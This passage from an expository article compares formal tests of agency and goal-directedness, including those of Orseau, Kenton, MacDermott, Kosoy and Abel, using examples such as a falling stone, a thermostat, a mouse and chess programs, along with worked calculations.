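A chess program is a much less ambiguous case. The same position seldom comes up twice, so earlier moves barely improve the predictions of a device hypothesis of this kind. With 30 legal moves in each position, it assigns each new move a probability of about 1/30, whereas the predictions of an agent hypothesis improve with every good move. But nobody can calculate the best move in every chess position, so this version of the test can't be run on chess.

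Orseau and colleagues tried the test in a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The devices could respond only to the cell in front and to the last action, which still leaves about $10^{14}$ deterministic devices. The agents wanted to reach one of the balloons and knew the map. The table gives the logarithmic loss of each explanation, which is lower for the better one:

| Behavior | Device | Agent |
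|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A difference of 6.9, as in the second row, gives odds of nearly 1,000 to 1 in favor of an agent. The detour in the third row still looks like an agent's because the blue balloon is hard to reach. In the fourth row, the agent hypotheses allow for occasional changes of goal. If they didn't, their loss would be 92.1, and the same path would look like a device's.

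The test becomes less clear when the device hypotheses include every computer program. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of these programs can compute the best actions for a given goal, so any agent is also a device with a slightly longer description. The agent explanation can then score better only by a fixed amount, however long the system is observed. One remedy is to penalize devices for their computing time as well as their length. But the agent hypotheses aren't penalized for the time they spend planning, so now everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. This is a reasonable fix, but it shows how much the result depends on what the observer chooses to penalize.

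### Would it act differently?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this test considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues therefore count a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects.

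The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$. If it tries to go left, the probability is 0.3, so a mouse that wants the cheese tries to go right.

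Now an experimenter puts the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse starts going left, its choice depends on the consequences. The experimenter can also make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way, and the mouse should again switch sides.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses to get it. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese with a fixed probability wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer responds to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn such experiments into an algorithm that draws a diagram of a system and labels the decisions and goals in it. They prove the diagram is correct under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally after each change and that the experimenter can make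 every change the algorithm requires.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, it will turn on the cooler when the room is cold. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually isn't, because it no longer changes.

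By this standard, whether a chess program is an agent depends on how it works. Suppose the rules change so that checkmate loses the game. A neural network with fixed weights will keep trying to checkmate its opponent. A program that searches through possible games will stop trying to as soon as someone edits its copy of the rules. This difference seems real even if the two programs play identical moves under the usual rules. But it is odd to conclude that the first program isn't an agent when it beats a grandmaster. Where its goal came from doesn't matter for many purposes, such as predicting its next move.

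### How well does a goal predict behavior?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) returns to Dennett's idea but gives a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. Its measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, compares two predictions of a system's choices, one assuming that the system pursues a utility function $U$ with some degree of skill and the other assuming that it chooses at random.

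For a single decision, the first prediction uses a policy $\pi_\beta$ that picks each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the expected utility of the action. A $\beta$ of zero means random choices, and a very high $\beta$ means nearly perfect ones. Among all policies with the same expected utility, this is the most random one, so it assumes nothing about the system except its goal and its skill. The score of a policy $\pi$ is

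$$\max_\beta\; E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \Big(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{n_t}\Big)\Big],$$

where $a_t$ is the action in situation $s_t$ and $n_t$ is the number of available actions.

Suppose a mouse sees the cheese on one side and goes toward it 80% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the best fit is $\beta = \ln 2$, which predicts 80%. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69.

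The method fits $\beta$ to the behavior, so the units of utility don't affect the score. The score is zero if the system chooses at random or if its choices can't affect the utility. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding the cheese is as unlikely by chance as always reaching it.

The thermostat that responds correctly to 20 readings scores $20 \ln 2$, or about 13.9, for the goal of staying near its setting. A thermostat that is stuck on gets zero for this goal if the stakes on cold and warm days are equal. Often we don't know the goal in advance. In that case, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. If the class includes every function of the room's temperature, the stuck thermostat also scores 13.9, because staying on is the best way to make the room as hot as possible.

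The choice of variables matters just as much. Any system without randomness gets the highest possible score for goals about its own actions, because one of those goals is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would tell us little. A falling stone scores zero if falling is its only option, but if we add the option of hovering, it gets the highest possible score for the goal of reaching the ground.

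If a system's decisions affect a target only through some intermediate variables, the system is provably at least as goal-directed toward those variables as toward the target. For instance, a chess program affects the result of a game only through the final position, so it is at least as goal-directed toward the final position as toward the result. An observer can therefore look for evidence of a distant goal in the system's nearer effects, without waiting to see whether its plan succeeds.

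### Ten bits of luck

Kosoy's measure of intelligence is based on how hard it would be to do as well by luck. Let $\xi$ be a probability distribution over policies, and let $V_U(\pi)$ be the value of policy $\pi$ for the utility function $U$. The intelligence of $\pi$ is

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi' \sim \xi}\big[V_U(\pi') \ge V_U(\pi)\big].$$

If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the result is 10 bits. If 32 in 1,024 do, it is 5 bits.

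A high value of $g$ doesn't by itself show that something is an agent. A table is extremely good at being exactly the table that it is. Kosoy therefore subtracts the *complexity* of the utility function, $K(U)$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it:

$$\text{agency}(\pi) = \max_U \big(g(\pi \mid U) - K(U)\big).$$

Describing a table completely takes an enormous number of bits, and subtracting them cancels out the table's success. The same subtraction helps to infer what an agent wants, because the probability of a utility function $U$ is proportional to $2^{g - K(U)}$, where $g$ is the system's score on $U$ in bits and $K(U)$ is the number of bits needed to describe $U$. If a system scores 12 bits on a goal that takes 4 bits to describe, and 14 bits on one that takes 9, the first goal is $2^{8-5} = 8$ times as likely.

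There is a good statistical reason to subtract exactly this amount. For any fixed goal, the chance that a random policy scores at least $k$ bits is at most $2^{-k}$. But someone who searches through enough goals will eventually find one at which the policy looks brilliant. If each goal has to exceed $k$ by its own length, the chance that a random policy passes for at least one goal is at most

$$\sum_U 2^{-(k + K(U))} \le 2^{-k},$$

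since the terms $2^{-K(U)}$ add up to at most 1 when no program is the beginning of another.

The distribution $\xi$ has to favor simple policies. If every action under $\xi$ were chosen by a coin toss, a heater that stayed on for 1,000 steps would achieve 1,000 bits for the goal "keep the heater on." That goal takes perhaps 20 bits to describe, so the heater would look like a strong agent. If $\xi$ instead gives a policy a probability of about $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length of its shortest program, "always on" is a fairly likely policy. The heater achieves only about 20 bits, and subtracting the length of the goal's description leaves roughly zero.

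But counting only the length of programs creates the problem that Orseau and colleagues found. "Work out the best policy for $U$" is a program only slightly longer than $U$, if the best policy is computable and the environment is simple. A random policy therefore has a probability of at least about $2^{-K(U)}$ of doing as well as any agent, so no system can score much above zero. Kosoy's solution is to count computing time as well. If the logarithm of the running time is added to the program's length, a program that searches through $2^{300}$ possibilities counts as 300 bits longer than an equally short program that takes one step.

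Suppose the rules of chess take 2,000 bits to describe, and the least complex program that plays as well as ours searches through $2^{300}$ possibilities. The search adds about 300 bits, so that program's complexity is about 2,300 bits and our program scores about $2{,}300 - 2{,}000 = 300$. The contrived goal "make exactly the moves this program makes" doesn't give a higher score, because its description has to include the program. The thermostat's rule is about as complex as its goal, so it scores close to zero. Chess programs look more like agents than thermostats do, seemingly because a chess program's goal is much easier to state than to achieve.

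One drawback of the measure is that no program can compute $K(U)$ for every utility function, so an observer has to estimate it. Another is that it can identify the wrong goal because it favors simple ones. People's behavior might serve "certain chemical states in human brains" about as well as it serves human happiness in a fuller sense. If the chemical states have the shorter description, the measure favors them, and an AI system that relied on the measure to help its user might pursue those states instead of the user's happiness in the fuller sense.

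### Comparing the verdicts

The table applies each test to the three examples. Some verdicts come directly from the works above, and the rest follow from the definitions.

| Test | Falling stone | Thermostat | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | Device | Borderline | Agent |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent | Agent only together with its designers | Agent if it searches using the current rules; a fixed network only together with its training |
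| MacDermott and colleagues | Zero, if it has no alternative to falling | High for the room's temperature | High for winning, if it plays well |
| Kosoy | About zero | About zero | High |

The tests give the same result for the stone, except on its options. They give different results for the thermostat because they measure different things. The thermostat reliably produces a certain temperature, and MacDermott and colleagues measure that kind of reliability. But the rule it follows is as simple as the goal, and it would keep following the rule if the rule stopped working.

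The best test depends on why we are asking. Someone who wants to know whether a system will pursue its goal after its surroundings change should use an experiment like the one with the mouse, since a high score under familiar conditions doesn't show this, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. Their score can also differ greatly between two almost identical policies if a different first move leads them into different situations. But someone who has only a record of past behavior can't run the experiment and has to compare explanations.

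### Tests on trained systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from small artificial worlds. MacDermott and colleagues used a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to walk past a cliff to reach a goal while wind sometimes pushes it toward the edge. As they increased the share of the best policy's actions replaced with random ones from 10% to 90%, the score fell steadily toward zero.

In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four. The best policy's score for the actual goal fell, because more policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of trying. The score stayed high when the method selected the utility function, because the policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if only those squares were the goal. They warn that larger problems may take too much computation, and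 they hope to apply the measure to a neural network's internal states as well as its behavior.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether commercial language models fully use their abilities to pursue a goal they are given. It estimates a model's abilities from smaller tasks, then checks whether the model uses them fully on the whole task. Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, fell short of what their abilities should have allowed, and prompts urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. The test helps separate effort from ability, but it assumes that the model has the goal it was given, so it can't show whether the model is pursuing some other goal.

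### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel and colleagues argue that no test could give a verdict independent of the observer's choices. They start with four conditions for agency, which they take largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his coauthors, and argue that each condition requires a choice:

- An agent needs a boundary, and there are usually several reasonable places to draw one.
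- It must be the source of its own actions, unlike a wall that falls because a wrecking ball hits it. Whether this is true can depend on which variables appear in the causal model, as Kenton and colleagues also say of their own test.
- It must have a goal, and some principle has to separate meaningful goals from trivial ones.
- It must adapt, but a policy that responds differently to different inputs can count either as adapting or as following one fixed rule.

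They call a set of such choices a *reference frame* and conclude that agency is always relative to one. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and do not define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof.

The formal tests support the claim that some choices are unavoidable. The thermostat's probability of being an agent fell from 0.66 to 0.37 when the observer considered more goals, and the stone's score depended on whether hovering was an option. But Abel and colleagues claim only that some systems, or most, meet a given condition in one frame and not in another. This doesn't show that every system's status as an agent depends on the frame. A system might meet each of the four conditions in some frame but never all four in the same one, and then it would not be an agent in any frame.

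Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to a frame. A train's speed is relative too, but once we pick a frame, its speed is a matter of fact, and we can convert it to other frames using exact rules. They leave open whether good principles exist for choosing a frame for agency, and suggest predictive power as one candidate. By that standard, a frame in which stones can hover is a poor choice, because stones never hover.

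Kosoy's measure offers a partial answer. The length of a program depends on the programming language, but switching between two general-purpose languages changes every length by at most a fixed number of bits. If this number is 50 and the penalty for computing time stays the same, $g$ and $K(U)$ can each change by about 50 bits, so the score can change by about 100. That is enough to change whether a thermostat counts as an agent, but not whether a chess program that scores 300 does. For very complicated behavior with a simple goal, all but the most contrived languages should therefore give the same classification. But the measure applies only after someone has decided which program to evaluate, so it doesn't determine where the agent ends.
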